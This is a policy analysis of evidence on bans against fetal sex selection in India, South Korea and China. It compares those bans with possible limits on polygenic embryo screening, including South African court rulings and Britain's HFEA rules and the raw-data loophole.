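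All this evidence compares one period with another, with no comparison group unaffected by the law. The Act also came just as ultrasound was spreading fastest, helped by freer imports and then by scanners made in India. The level ratio in Delhi over those ten years is equally consistent with the law having no effect and with it offsetting some of the effect of cheaper scans.

### Families whose first child was a girl

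Later studies use data on individual births and compare couples by the sex of their first child. Few Indian couples in the 1990s aborted a first pregnancy because of sex, so the sex of the first child was close to random. Couples whose first child was a girl were much more likely to select the sex of later children. A ban that works should therefore raise the share of girls among those couples' later children and make little difference to couples who already have a son.

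Rastogi and Sharma (2022), in *Unwanted daughters*, measured the ban's effect on the share of girls among about 333,000 second and later births between 1989 and 2002. They compared the 34 states and territories that the national Act newly covered with two others: Maharashtra, and Jammu and Kashmir, which had no ban until 2002. Across all these births, the share of girls did not change significantly. It rose by 1.5 percentage points in families with a first-born girl and fell by 1 point in families with a first-born boy, though that fall could easily be chance. Rastogi and Sharma emphasise the 2.5-point difference between the two kinds of family, but 1 point of it comes from families with a first-born boy, which the law should hardly have affected.

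In a test suited to the small number of comparison states, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 7%, slightly above the usual 5% cut-off. The rise came mainly from third births. As expected, the researchers found no effect among first births.

About 31% of births in the survey were later births to families with a first-born girl. If the 1.5-point gain in that group is right, the law lowered the ratio for all births by about two boys per 100 girls, which is within Nandi and Deolalikar's range. Nandi's follow-up, *The Unintended Effects of a Ban on Sex-Selective Abortion on Infant Mortality*, found a similar but smaller effect in another survey. *Can Legal Bans on Sex Detection Technology Reduce Gender Discrimination?* (Dasgupta and Sharma, 2021) puts that effect at a 1% rise in the odds of a girl, or roughly one fewer boy per 100 girls.

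Comparing families within a state removes some doubts about Maharashtra, such as whether it changed how well it recorded girls. The most important doubt remains, because if sex selection was growing faster in Maharashtra, the growth would have appeared in precisely the families with a first-born girl. The best evidence against this explanation is that Rastogi and Sharma got much the same result when they dropped either comparison state. Jammu and Kashmir had no ban in those years and Maharashtra had one throughout, and it would be odd for unrelated trends in two such different states to bias the estimate equally.

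The law seems to have worked mainly on poorer households. In *Unwanted Daughters*, an earlier version of the study, Rastogi and Sharma (2020) found a gain in girls of 4.1 to 4.3 points among the poorest 60% of households. They found no effect among the richest 40%, who had practiced more sex selection before the ban. They think richer families could still pay for a private scan or travel to get one.

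This pattern may also explain how a rarely enforced law could have had an effect. There were very few convictions in its first decade, but doctors who feared losing their licences might have refused most requests or charged more for the risk. A higher price would have kept out poorer couples but had little effect on richer ones. Nobody has good data on what illegal scans cost before and after 1996, so this is a guess.

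In the 2020 version, the effect of the ban was no longer significant when the researchers compared only children of the same mother. They take this to mean that the ban led more families to have daughters, instead of changing the mix of children within each family, but it could also mean that the effect is fragile. Together, the Indian studies make a modest effect more likely than none, and they do not support the claim that the ban simply failed.

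### Girls who were born because of the ban

Couples who could not select before birth but still wanted a son could keep having children until they had a boy, or spend less on a daughter than on her brothers. Researchers have looked for both forms of substitution in children's schooling, health and survival.

Rastogi and Sharma compared the schooling of men and women born before and after the ban, in newly covered states and in the two comparison states. After the ban, women fell further behind men by 2.3 percentage points in finishing grade 10, 3.5 points in finishing grade 12 and 3.2 points in entering university. The gap widened because men's schooling improved while women's did not change. They infer that families concentrated their money on sons. The effect again came from the poorer 60% of households, and larger family size did not explain it. Under the stricter test for a small number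 of comparison states, only the grade 10 result stayed significant in the full sample.

Sanjay and Dey reached the opposite conclusion in a 2019 study, which found that women's schooling rose after the ban. Their only comparison state was Jammu and Kashmir, and they compared women born in the 1970s with women born around 2000. Much besides the Act changed in girls' education over that period, so Rastogi and Sharma's narrower window is more convincing. Rastogi and Sharma also found a benefit that partly offset the loss. Women in newly covered states married later, possibly because there were more women per available man, and parents may have invested in a daughter's schooling to improve her prospects.

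The evidence on survival is more worrying. Dasgupta and Sharma used four rounds of the National Family Health Survey, covering about two million children, to compare girls with their own brothers. After the ban, girls' mortality relative to their brothers' was 17–18% higher in the first month, 13–15% higher in the first year and 10–12% higher before age five. Girls also fell behind their brothers in height and weight for their age, by about 0.17 and 0.16 standard deviations among second and later children. Mothers breastfed them for slightly less time.

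Nandi's follow-up study generally found no change in girls' relative infant mortality. Part of his disagreement with Dasgupta and Sharma comes from the method, because he did find a very small increase when he also compared children of the same mother. Dasgupta and Sharma report that their result also holds without that comparison, and when both comparison states are left out. But without those states, everyone in the sample came under the ban in the same year, so any other change in how Indian families treated girls in the late 1990s would look like an effect of the law. The gap in deaths between girls and boys showed no clear trend in the ten years before the ban, which supports Dasgupta and Sharma's interpretation.

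In an article summarising their later estimates, Dasgupta and Sharma report that child mortality in families with a first-born girl was about 25% higher after the ban than the average level, for boys as well as girls. These families became 0.7 percentage points more likely to have a child in any given year, and the researchers think that more siblings meant less care for each. The 2021 paper put the increase in mortality at 11% to 15%. Because the estimate nearly doubled between versions, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

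Even so, the extra deaths don't seem to have cancelled the extra births. In the late 1990s about 95 of every 1,000 Indian children died before the age of five. A 10–12% rise in girls' mortality would mean about ten more deaths per 1,000 girls. Dasgupta and Sharma estimate that the share of girls among births rose by around 2%, or at least 20 extra girls per 1,000. On these rough numbers, the extra deaths would have cancelled up to half of the gain. Nandi and Deolalikar's count, which covers only children alive at the census, also suggests a net increase.

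The Act also burdened doctors who never scan a fetus, because it requires anyone who uses ultrasound to register. In 2016 Tabaie surveyed the anaesthesia departments of eight teaching hospitals in Punjab, where ultrasound would help staff place nerve blocks and lines into large veins. Only two departments had certified anaesthetists. A third department had a machine but no certificate, and one anaesthetist had waited nearly two years to register a scanner. The sample is tiny, but the delay directly harms patients whose care has nothing to do with pregnancy.

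### Why South Korea's ratio returned to normal

Of the three countries, the sex imbalance at birth disappeared only in South Korea, where doctors also faced the most credible threat to their licences. Park and Cho argued in 1995 that South Korea's tighter restrictions of 1990 had worked (cited in Nandi and Deolalikar).

The yearly figures partly support this view. The ratio was 109 when the ban passed in 1987 and reached 117 in 1990, so the law alone deterred few people. It then dropped to 112 in 1991, after the government suspended eight doctors. But 1990 was a Year of the Horse, and a Korean superstition holds that girls born in one grow up headstrong. Some parents avoided having daughters that year, so part of the drop would have happened anyway. By 1993 the ratio had risen back to 115. It fell steadily only after the second round of enforcement in 1994, reaching 108 in 1997 and 106 in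 2007.

South Korea's sex ratio at birth stayed normal for years after prosecutors had stopped bringing cases. This is the strongest argument against enforcement as the main cause of the ratio's return to normal. The Constitutional Court accepted it in 2024 and attributed the normal ratio to a change in people's values.

*The Decline of Son Preference in South Korea* (Chung and Das Gupta, 2007) used national fertility surveys to study the fall in son preference. About 40% of married women said in 1991 that they must have a son, compared with about 17% in 2003. About a quarter of this fall came from women moving into groups that had always cared less about sons, such as city dwellers and the educated. The rest came from a change of attitude across the whole society, including among rural and less educated women.

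Economic development is part of the answer, but sex ratios did not improve steadily with it. South Korea's ratio worsened during the fast growth of the 1980s because more couples could afford scans and couples wanted fewer children. Nandi and Deolalikar found a similar pattern in India, where the ratio worsened most in villages with the largest gains in female literacy and in towns where more women had joined the workforce. City life and paid work later reduced the need for a son, as adult children moved away, daughters could earn, and parents relied less on a son's household in old age.

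Changes in women's legal position probably reinforced the new attitudes, but some came too late to have started them. South Korea made inheritance more equal from 1991. The family register that placed each household under a male head lasted until 2008, by which time the sex ratio at birth had almost returned to normal.

Falling demand for sons plausibly explains why the sex ratio stayed normal, but enforcement may have brought its decline forward by a few years. In 1994 about a quarter of married women still said they must have a son, and families who already had two daughters were selecting heavily for boys. In 1993 about two boys were born for every girl among third and later children. A doctor who refused to reveal the sex in those years could have prevented an abortion that the same couple would not have wanted ten years later. No study has a comparison group to measure this effect, because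 the ban covered the whole country at once.

China's sex ratio at birth has fallen less, and several causes also overlap there. According to the research that Dasgupta and Sharma review, punishing scan providers had little effect on the ratio, whereas monitoring women in their second pregnancy prevented more abortions. The improvement since 2010 also coincides with the end of the one-child policy. From 2016, every couple could have a second child, so parents whose first child was a girl could still try for a son.

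### Money, messages and property rights

If demand for sons decides the outcome in the long run, governments might do better to reduce that demand directly, but this has proved difficult. Rastogi and Sharma describe two Indian reforms that backfired. In one, a state government paid couples to have fewer children or more girls, with the largest reward for those who stopped at a single daughter. The economist S. Anukriti found that more couples stopped at one child, but only if that child was a boy, and that the state's sex ratio worsened. A family that wanted a son could still collect a smaller payment by having one son and stopping.

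The other reform gave daughters an equal right to inherit. Bhalotra and colleagues (2020) found that it strengthened the preference for sons. Abortions of female fetuses and deaths of girls increased, and more couples kept having children until they had a boy. Many parents wanted to keep land within the male line, and daughters could now claim a share of it. Equal inheritance may be right for other reasons, and it may change attitudes over a generation, but in the short run it gave some parents a new reason to select for sons.

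Pensions are more promising because they reduce a parent's need for a son without making a daughter more expensive. Nandi and Deolalikar recommend them for this reason. Ebenstein and Leung found in 2010 that the sex ratio in rural China had risen more slowly in places with an old-age pension programme. But local officials chose where to offer the programmes, so those places may have differed in other ways.

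The evidence on changing attitudes is mostly indirect. Dasgupta and Sharma cite a study by Jensen and Oster in which women in Indian villages reported a weaker preference for sons after cable television arrived. In another study, classroom discussions in Haryana made teenagers, especially boys, more supportive of gender equality. Neither study shows that the participants went on to have more daughters.

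India's largest test of combining messages with a ban is *Beti Bachao Beti Padhao* (Save Girls, Educate Girls), which began in 100 districts in 2015. The government broadcast radio jingles and television messages and sent exhibition vans to villages. It also told local officials to monitor births, register clinics and run sting operations. A survey in 14 states found that nearly 88% of people had heard of the programme.

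Dasgupta and Sharma compared these districts with others before and after the launch and found no change in the share of girls among births. In families with a first-born girl, fewer later-born babies died in their first month, and children were taller and heavier for their age. Mothers also breastfed later-born girls for longer. The researchers write that the campaign narrowed the gap in newborn deaths between girls and boys, but their estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Their data end within 18 months of the launch, too soon for a change in attitudes to affect many pregnancies. The campaign also coincided with stricter enforcement, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

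Longer records are available for Haryana, one of the programme's main targets. An early study found that the state's sex ratio at birth improved between 2005 and 2016, but did not compare it with other states. According to Business Standard's figures from registered births, the ratio fell from 111 boys per 100 girls (900 girls per 1,000 boys) in 2016 to 109 (916) in 2023, then rose to 110 (910) in 2024, the state's worst result in eight years.

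## Where the comparison with polygenic scores holds and where it breaks

India's ban on revealing fetal sex probably led to more girls being born, but it also withheld harmless information from millions of couples who would never have aborted a daughter. Whether a government should treat polygenic scores the same way depends on how similar the two cases are.

Fetal sex determination and polygenic scoring of embryos both begin with a test that doctors need for good reasons but that also yields other information. That information is harmless by itself, and the harm comes when many couples privately use it to make the same choice. One couple who want a boy can't distort a country's sex ratio, just as one couple who want a tall child can't make short people feel unwelcome.

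### Restricting the information instead of the choice

The argument for banning disclosure is that nobody can police the choice later. In India and China, a couple seeking a sex-selective abortion can give another reason for it. The motive is even easier to hide in IVF. A law against choosing embryos for IQ would catch mainly people who admitted to it, because the doctor has to transfer one embryo or another, and a couple can say they chose theirs for its grade under the microscope.

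The argument assumes that people who see a score will use it. The best evidence for this is an experiment in *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits* (Awad, Colombatto and colleagues, 2026). People in it acted on information about IQ and behaviour that a separate group was less willing to ask for. Awad told the Uehiro Oxford Institute that psychologists call it deliberate ignorance when people avoid information they still care about.

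Some parents may want scores only to prepare for a child. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,427 American adults. For behavioural traits, 47% approved of screening to prepare and 36% approved of screening to pick an embryo. For physical traits, 42% and 30% did. A law could let parents prepare without letting them choose by delaying disclosure until after the birth. South Korea's 32-week limit worked on the same principle. The laboratory would also have to withhold the scores of any frozen sibling embryos, because the couple might use those embryos later.

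Opponents of restriction appeal to autonomy, to a right to know and to the unfairness of penalising people who would do no harm.

*Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* (Haining, Savulescu and colleagues, 2024) describes reproductive autonomy as perhaps the most prominent argument for allowing scores, but also explains why scores may not serve it well. Poor information can mislead a couple, and in competitive societies people may feel pushed to buy every extra test. Even accurate scores can leave parents with a baffling choice, for example between an embryo with a 5% risk of type 2 diabetes by age 50 and one with a 10% risk of Alzheimer's disease by age 80. Alzheimer's may seem worse today, but eighty years of research could make it easier to live with than diabetes. These problems are good reasons for independent counselling but weaker reasons for a ban, because doctors usually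 respond to confusing information by explaining it better.

A right to know fits fetal sex better than it fits polygenic scores. South Korea's Constitutional Court recognised a right to learn the sex without obstruction, but the doctor can already see the sex, whereas a polygenic score doesn't exist until someone calculates it. Parents have a stronger claim to the raw embryo data than to the scores, because the laboratory already holds the data, and they can use it to have the scores calculated elsewhere.

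The complaint that a ban also affects innocent users is powerful against the Indian law. In 2022–24 India was short of about 34 girls for every 1,000 boys born. Nandi and Deolalikar's estimates imply that the shortage would be larger by 14 to 26 girls without the law. If abortion explains the whole shortage, couples would abort 2.5% to 3% of pregnancies because of the fetus's sex if there were no ban. Since about half of fetuses are girls, roughly five or six couples in a hundred would be willing to abort a girl, and the law also withholds the fetus's sex from the other 94 or 95. Their loss is small, though, because they learn the sex at birth.

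Unlike a ban on fetal sex determination, a ban on embryo scores would affect few people who only want the information, because hardly anyone would pay thousands of dollars for a ranking of embryos without meaning to use it. But a couple who wanted only to lower a child's risk of diabetes would lose a benefit they couldn't get back later. The dispute is therefore more about whether acting on the scores is wrong than about people who would ignore them.

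### Six differences that affect control

| | Fetal sex | Polygenic scores | Control of scores is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | One near-certain fact | Many weak probabilities | Easier to prove, harder to define |
| Acting on it | An abortion | Picking one embryo over another | Harder |
| Where it happens | Anywhere with a scanner | A fertility clinic | Easier |
| Trace in statistics | Skewed sex ratio at birth | Almost none | Harder |
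| Demand | Concentrated in some families and regions | Nearly universal for health | Harder |
| Children born under a ban | Some are unwanted girls | Parents can't tell what they missed | Less costly |

Indian inspectors rarely find evidence that a doctor has disclosed the sex of a fetus, because the doctor can see it by accident and reveal it with one word. A polygenic score has to be calculated deliberately: a laboratory must produce a file, a company must run its software and somebody must pay, which leaves records that an investigator can seize. But there is much less evidence against a doctor who already has the ranking and remarks that the third embryo looks best.

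A ban on polygenic scores is harder to define than a ban on fetal sex determination, because the scores cover dozens of diseases and traits and their accuracy keeps changing. Governments can also justify restricting the scores as a way to protect buyers from bad predictions, a reason that never applied to ultrasound. That reason weakens as the scores improve, so a government that relied on it alone would eventually have to argue that accurate scores are harmful too.

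Abortion is a physical and emotional burden, and some couples who wanted a son will have accepted a daughter to avoid it. An IVF couple with several embryos have to choose among them anyway, so choosing by score adds no comparable burden. A use ban would have to specify which reasons for that choice are acceptable. The conservative critics Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025) reject the contrast with abortion in *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, a Heritage Foundation report, quoting the editor Ari Schulman's line that "embryo screening prevents disease by killing the patient". For anyone who gives an embryo the moral status of a patient, the objection also applies to PGT-M and much ordinary IVF.

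There are far fewer fertility clinics than ultrasound rooms. Ishii lists about 1.1 million IVF cycles in China in 2019, a year with more than 14 million births, most of which will have involved several scans. The group in Ghaziabad did scans in the back of a moving car, which would not be possible with embryo transfers. Having fewer, fixed sites to inspect is the clearest advantage a regulator of embryo scores would have over India's inspectors. That advantage covers the biopsy and the transfer but not the calculation of the score, which needs only a data file.

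The number of IVF patients could also grow. About 30% of respondents in Furrer and colleagues' survey said they would probably or definitely consider IVF solely for polygenic screening, while 45% said they probably or definitely would not. Because IVF is expensive and physically demanding, the share who would actually do so is surely much lower than 30%.

Researchers could measure the effect of the sex bans, however imperfectly, because birth records include sex and the natural ratio is known. Selection by polygenic score would leave hardly any trace. IVF accounts for roughly 3% of American births. If all those parents chose the best of five embryos for IQ, their children would gain about 4.9 points on average, and the national average would rise by about 0.15. If they all selected against type 2 diabetes instead, a national rate of 10% would fall to about 9.8%, decades later. Nobody could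 separate either change from the effects of schooling or diet. Regulators would therefore need a register of embryo tests and transfers. Germany already registers every embryo test that its ethics commissions consider, according to Haining and colleagues.

Son preference varied by region and was strongest in families who already had a daughter, so China could concentrate its monitoring on second pregnancies. The wish for a healthy child is not concentrated in this way, so regulators could not target their monitoring as easily. South Korea's ban became unnecessary once most parents stopped caring whether they had a son, but parents are unlikely to stop caring about cancer, and no government would want them to. People disagree, however, about whether to select for traits such as height or personality at all, and for some traits they would choose in opposite directions.

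The last difference favours restriction. After India's ban, some girls were born to families who had wanted a boy, and Dasgupta and Sharma found that more of them died young. Parents who never see an embryo's scores can't single out the resulting child in this way. A ban on disclosing scores would therefore avoid the worst side effect found in India, unless parents bought a score after the birth and treated the child worse because of it.

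### South Africa's rule on one trait

In 2012 South Africa's health minister issued regulations that forbade sex selection of embryos except to avoid serious sex-linked or sex-limited disease. The lawyer Sheetal Soni and the philosopher Julian Savulescu pointed out in 2021, in The Hastings Center's *Polygenic Embryo Screening*, that the rules mentioned no other trait, so parents could ask for polygenic screening as an addition to IVF. Nothing in the rules stopped parents from choosing an embryo for its predicted height, for example.

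Then the rule on sex fell as well. An association of lawyers and people with experience of infertility challenged it. According to the North Gauteng High Court's judgment in *Surrogacy Advisory Group v Minister of Health* (2022), the minister argued that sex selection is intrinsically unethical, reinforces discrimination and may upset the balance of the sexes. *Building a Progressive Reproductive Law in South Africa* reports that the court agreed that selecting for sex without a medical reason is inherently sexist, but held that a woman's procreative freedom, including the freedom to learn the sex of an embryo, outweighed this. The judge also found it odd that a woman could lawfully end a first-trimester pregnancy for any reason but couldn't avoid the pregnancy by choosing an embryo for its sex.

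The court gave the minister a year to fix the regulations, but the minister didn't, and the ban lapsed in 2023. In March 2025 the council that regulates the country's health professionals removed its own prohibition from its ethical guidance.

The minister had offered no evidence that sex selection had skewed the sex ratio at birth in South Africa, where surveys show little preference for sons. The South Korean court likewise relied on the fact that the country's sex ratio had returned to normal. A ban on polygenic scores would be hard to defend in courts that reason this way, because the harm, even if real, would barely show up in population statistics.

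A legislature can avoid the gap by listing what is allowed. Australia's national guidelines, as Haining and colleagues describe them, permit testing to avoid conditions that would "severely limit the quality of life" of the person born, and leave each case to clinicians. A 2023 revision names the older embryo tests and omits PGT-P. Britain also uses a list of permitted conditions. Under such a rule, testing for a new trait is forbidden until someone approves it, so the seller has to justify the test. But an expert body has to decide which conditions are bad enough, and it may take years to approve a useful test.

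### Who would bear the harms

The selected child would bear any side effects on other traits. Ishii cites a 2022 study that found a causal link between higher IQ and Parkinson's disease, and warns that widespread selection for intelligence could lead to more cases of the disease. Haining and colleagues write that selecting for educational attainment raises the risk of bipolar disorder. They also note that many diseases occur together, so avoiding one may lower the risk of others.

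It is less clear that such a child has a complaint. If the parents had chosen another embryo, this child would not exist, which philosophers call the non-identity problem. Haining and colleagues accept that when a couple are having IVF anyway, adding scores can't harm the child in the usual sense of leaving the child worse off. On this view, extra cases of Parkinson's disease are still bad for society, but they don't wrong anyone in particular.

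When couples have IVF only to obtain scores, the woman takes on risks she could have avoided, including pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy), and the baby is more likely to be born early or underweight. The couple may also go through several cycles in search of a better embryo and discard more embryos. Haining and colleagues consider IVF for this purpose the strongest case for limiting parents' freedom, particularly if the biopsy turns out to damage embryos.

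False expectations affect a child who already exists, so the non-identity problem doesn't arise. Ishii argues that parents who trust scores too much may be the least likely to provide the schooling or diet the predicted trait depends on. Others may impose a strict regime to make the prediction come true, which an adolescent may resent. Waters and colleagues cite a *Wired* article about teenagers whose parents chose egg or sperm donors, or screened embryos, for particular traits. A psychologist told the magazine that some felt like projects instead of people. This is one clinician's impression, and people who consult a psychologist are not typical. Many parents who expect a guarantee will be disappointed, since scores often rank siblings in the wrong order.

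Disabled people would bear the stigma. Rahim's *Designer Babies?* describes the expressivist critique, which holds that selecting against a condition implies that people who live with it are worth less. Many disability advocates go further and deny that disability is a problem to solve. They attribute most of its disadvantages to discrimination, and many disabled people rate their quality of life about as highly as others do. Rahim also gives the usual reply, that vaccinating against a disease doesn't imply that people who have it are worth less. But a vaccine protects someone who will exist either way, while selection determines who will exist, which is what the critics find insulting. Their argument is most persuasive for conditions that many people live with contentedly. It is less persuasive against selecting for a modestly lower risk of heart disease, because few people regard that risk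 as part of who they are.

Unequal access to screening would disadvantage families who can't afford it. Peter Singer, whom Rahim quotes, warns that the wealthy could write their advantages into their children's genes. Haining and colleagues answer that a ban imposed because access is unequal would make some people worse off and nobody better off. Their argument is convincing for disease, because one child's lower risk of diabetes takes nothing from another child, but less so for height or IQ, where part of the benefit comes from outcompeting others for jobs and university places. Soni and Savulescu propose that the state make screening available to everyone. Public funding would not close the whole gap, because current scores predict less well for people without European ancestry.

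### Parental choice and the charge of eugenics

In *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, the science writer Ball (2026) applies the term to a company that lets parents pick the embryo they find most acceptable. Defenders of parental choice reply that historical eugenics was coercion by the state, which sterilised people it judged unfit. Some accept the label "liberal eugenics" when parents decide. They also appeal to procreative beneficence, a principle associated with Savulescu, which holds that parents who can select a child should choose the one likely to have the best life. Savulescu co-wrote three of the works discussed here: the review with Haining, the experiment with Awad and the essay with Soni.

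Orchid's founder, Noor Siddiqui, whose mother has a hereditary disease that causes blindness, has called the genetic lottery unfair and compares embryo selection to the care parents take in planning a nursery or preschool. Delian Asparouhov, an investor in Nucleus, told the *Washington Post* that people already practise a form of eugenics when they choose a spouse. Waters and colleagues object that a spouse, unlike an embryo, also makes a choice.

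India's sex ratio shows that parents' choices can cause social harm without state coercion. No government asked Indian parents to abort girls, and the Indian state made it a crime to help them do so, yet millions of private decisions produced a shortage of women. China's record is weaker evidence because the state's limits on births increased the pressure to select. Neither record shows that choices based on polygenic scores will cause similar harm, since parents would be choosing on many traits and with much weaker predictions.

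Company restraint hasn't ended trait prediction either. Genomic Prediction advertised screening for intellectual disability, then withdrew it. Its co-founder Stephen Hsu said that traits such as height and cognitive ability were too controversial and got in the way of reducing disease. Its customers could still get such predictions through Nucleus.

As a precaution, Ishii wants regulators and medical societies to warn the public now and to consider prohibiting selection by polygenic score, perhaps allowing cautious use for serious late-onset diseases later. His case is stronger for traits than for disease, because much of it concerns parents who misunderstand predictions, and good counselling could correct some of that. Ilic makes the narrower observation that laboratories can now obtain more information about an embryo than is clinically useful. A rule based on this would limit what laboratories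 report without requiring anyone to judge the parents' motives.

Haining and colleagues consider several options, including a fixed list of conditions, case-by-case approval and an information service independent of the clinics, but don't recommend a single system. They regard an unregulated market as somewhat undesirable but concede that strict rules may send couples abroad. They would require sellers to disclose commercial interests and explain what a score can't predict.

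Another proposal, which Rahim calls the welfarist model, would allow selection for any trait reliably linked to greater well-being. This avoids arguments over what counts as a disease. But where girls face discrimination, being a boy may predict a better life, so the rule could allow the sex selection that India, China and South Korea tried to stop. A welfarist law would need a separate exclusion for advantages that come from prejudice.

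### What the public accepts

When Furrer and colleagues first asked Americans about polygenic screening, 72% approved and 11% disapproved. Support for selecting embryos was 77% for physical health conditions and 72% for psychiatric ones, but only 36% for behavioural traits and 30% for physical traits. Skin colour was the least popular trait, with 19% in favour. The sample leaned liberal, but weighting it by political ideology gave similar results.

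This approval is shallow. In a separate experiment, Furrer and colleagues showed 192 people a list of 13 concerns, such as false expectations and eugenics, half of them at the start of the survey and half at the end. Approval was 43% among those who saw the concerns first and 71% among the rest. Most of this difference was in uncertainty, which was 43% among those who saw the concerns first and 19% among the rest, while disapproval was 14% and 10%. People seem not to have thought of the concerns unprompted, and seeing them made more people unsure than opposed. The review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* also cautions that high approval may reflect first impressions. It describes another American survey, of 6,823 people, in which 38% said they would probably use free and safe screening for educational attainment if they were already having IVF.

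Campaigners emphasise the worries in their polling. *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025), published by EPPC, a conservative think tank that wants limits on these tests, reports that four in five respondents had at least some concerns about how people could use embryo screening. That is compatible with Furrer and colleagues' results, in which most people approved and most also worried.

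Opinion differs more between societies. *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia* reports a survey of Muslim undergraduates in which 55% opposed polygenic embryo screening and about 21% supported it. Students at religious or other universities don't represent a whole country, but the gap with the American figures is wide enough to make a common international rule on traits unlikely.

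Small changes in wording matter too. Awad and colleagues found 61% of people open to testing for non-medical traits, more than in earlier surveys. They think much of the difference may come from asking about avoiding low IQ rather than selecting for high IQ, as earlier surveys did. Voters may well see a moral difference between the two, but a legislator can't easily write it into a disclosure rule, because clinics would use the same scores for both.

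## Controls at the fertility clinic

British law controls the testing of embryos as well as the choice between them. It lists the few reasons for which a clinic may test an embryo and forbids testing for any other reason. By December 2025 some patients had found a way around the law.

### The permitted purposes in British law

Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which Parliament amended in 2008, a clinic needs a licence from the HFEA to test embryos. A licence can authorise a test only to:

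- find an abnormality in a gene, a chromosome or the mitochondria (parts of the cell with their own DNA) that may prevent a live birth;
- find such an abnormality where there is a "particular risk" that the embryo has one and the HFEA accepts that it could cause serious disability or illness;
- establish the embryo's sex, where the child would be at particular risk of a serious condition that mainly affects one sex;
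- check whether the child's tissue would match that of a sick sibling who needs a transplant;
- settle doubt about whose eggs or sperm the clinic used.

PGT-A relies on the live-birth purpose, and PGT-M on the purpose for serious abnormalities. An HFEA committee approves PGT-M conditions one at a time. It had approved 1,982 by September 2025, according to the HFEA's staff paper for that month's meeting, and in May 2025 an application took 52 days on average. Applications rose to 84 in the year to March 2026, from 45 the year before, according to the HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026). The HFEA is reviewing old approvals, because better treatment can make a condition less serious than the law requires.

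The HFEA holds that polygenic screening serves none of these purposes. Diabetes in middle age doesn't prevent a live birth, and a risk score can't match tissue or establish whose sperm was used. Only the purpose covering serious abnormalities could apply. The HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, argues in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence* that a "particular risk" arises only when the patients or their relatives carry a serious heritable condition. Couples who want polygenic scores usually have no such finding, and the scores don't identify any one abnormality.

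The HFEA's chair, Julia Chain, drew the line differently in a December 2025 speech, *HFEA Chair, Julia Chain, on what genomics mean for fertility treatment*, saying that PGT-P assesses the likelihood of a condition instead of searching for its presence. That distinction is imperfect because British clinics may test for BRCA variants, which raise the risk of cancer without making it certain. The firmer difference is that the laboratory has something specific to look for when a family has a BRCA variant.

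BioNews' *PGT-P in the UK*, a reply to Thompson, objects that clinics offer PGT-A to couples with no family history of disease. That is true, but the Act doesn't require a particular risk for tests that concern live birth. The HFEA's reading of the law seems sound, though that doesn't settle whether the law is sensible. HFEA staff point out that the Act has no "best interest" test, so a clinic can't justify a test by showing that it would help the patient.

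### A ban on testing and a ban on transfer

The list of purposes works as a disclosure ban because it forbids clinics to produce the scores. Licence condition T89 reinforces it by limiting clinics to tests for conditions that the HFEA has expressly authorised. Condition T88 adds a use ban by forbidding clinics to transfer an embryo after an unauthorised test, including a test on material taken from the embryo. India's law also forbids finding out a fetus's sex and acting on it, but there an official has to show why a woman had an abortion. T88 applies to the embryo transfer, which only a licensed clinic can carry out.

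The wording of T88 fits a laboratory test better than a calculation. When a couple send a data file abroad, the only test on the embryo's cells is the chromosome check, which the HFEA authorises, so a clinic's lawyer could argue that T88 does not apply. If a court did count the calculation as a test, a couple who had scored all their embryos could not have any of them transferred in Britain, including the one the embryologist would have picked without the scores.

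Thompson takes a position between these two, in which a clinician breaks the law by acting on a patient's preference that is based on PGT-P results. This avoids punishing couples who looked at the scores and ignored them, but whether the clinician has broken the law then depends on the patient's reason, which the clinic may not know.

Clinics already receive genetic information they did not ask for. The HFEA's staff found that NHS laboratories report only what a clinic requests, while commercial companies occasionally add more. A company running a chromosome check may also report a microdeletion, a small missing stretch of DNA that may or may not cause serious illness. The HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 25 September 2025* (2025) record that the companies could filter out such findings but choose not to because they sell the same tests in many countries.

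The HFEA's board decided by a clear majority that a clinic may use an extra finding if it ordered the original test for a permitted purpose and the finding itself serves one. The staff paper adds that clinics should not go looking for such findings. It also describes an awkward case in which a chromosome check shows that all of a couple's embryos carry a condition that men are much less likely to develop, and the couple ask for a male embryo. If the HFEA has not approved sex selection for that condition, the clinic must refuse, even though everyone involved knows the risk.

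One board member noted that the HFEA has limited power to punish clinics that ignore its guidance, and asked whether the regulator could draw up a list of trusted testing companies. Such a list could keep laboratories from passing surplus information to clinics, where someone would have to decide whether to act on it.

### The raw-data route

In December 2025 The Guardian reported that couples were using data protection law to get round the ban (Devlin, 2025, *IVF couples in Britain use legal loophole to get IQ predictions*). They asked for their embryos' raw data and sent it abroad for predictions of IQ, height and health. The source was Cristina Hickman, an embryologist who founded the Avenues fertility clinic in London. According to Femtech World, Hickman had written to the HFEA about the practice the month before.

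In BioNews' *Why I think PGT-P should be legalised in the UK*, Hickman describes two patients at Avenues who had paid for PGT-A. They obtained the raw data from the testing laboratory, sent it to a company in the United States for scoring and told the clinic what they had done. Avenues took no part in the scoring and could not interpret the results for them. British clinics routinely ask patients, on the form that authorises thawing, whether they prefer a particular embryo. Patients don't have to explain their answer, so a couple can write down the number of the embryo with the best score without telling the clinic about the scoring.

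The HFEA knew of this possibility before newspapers reported it. Its staff paper of September 2025 lists the case of a patient who sends an embryo's genome to a foreign company and then asks the clinic to choose an embryo based on the results, and marks it "Not allowed under the Act".

The same file also reveals the embryo's sex, because only male embryos have a Y chromosome. Britain bans sex selection except to avoid serious disease. A laboratory can leave the sex out of its report, but a couple with the raw data can find it without a polygenic predictor, by counting the fragments that come from the Y chromosome. Raw data can therefore undermine the ban on sex selection too, and the result is far more certain than any polygenic score.

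More couples could use this route as PGT-A becomes more common. Chain cites a patient survey in which use of the test rose from 7% in 2021 to 13% in 2024. Ishii lists 68,341 British IVF cycles for 2019. If 13% of them included PGT-A, laboratories would produce embryo data for nearly 9,000 cycles a year. Avenues has reported two patients who sent their data away, and others may have done so without telling anyone.

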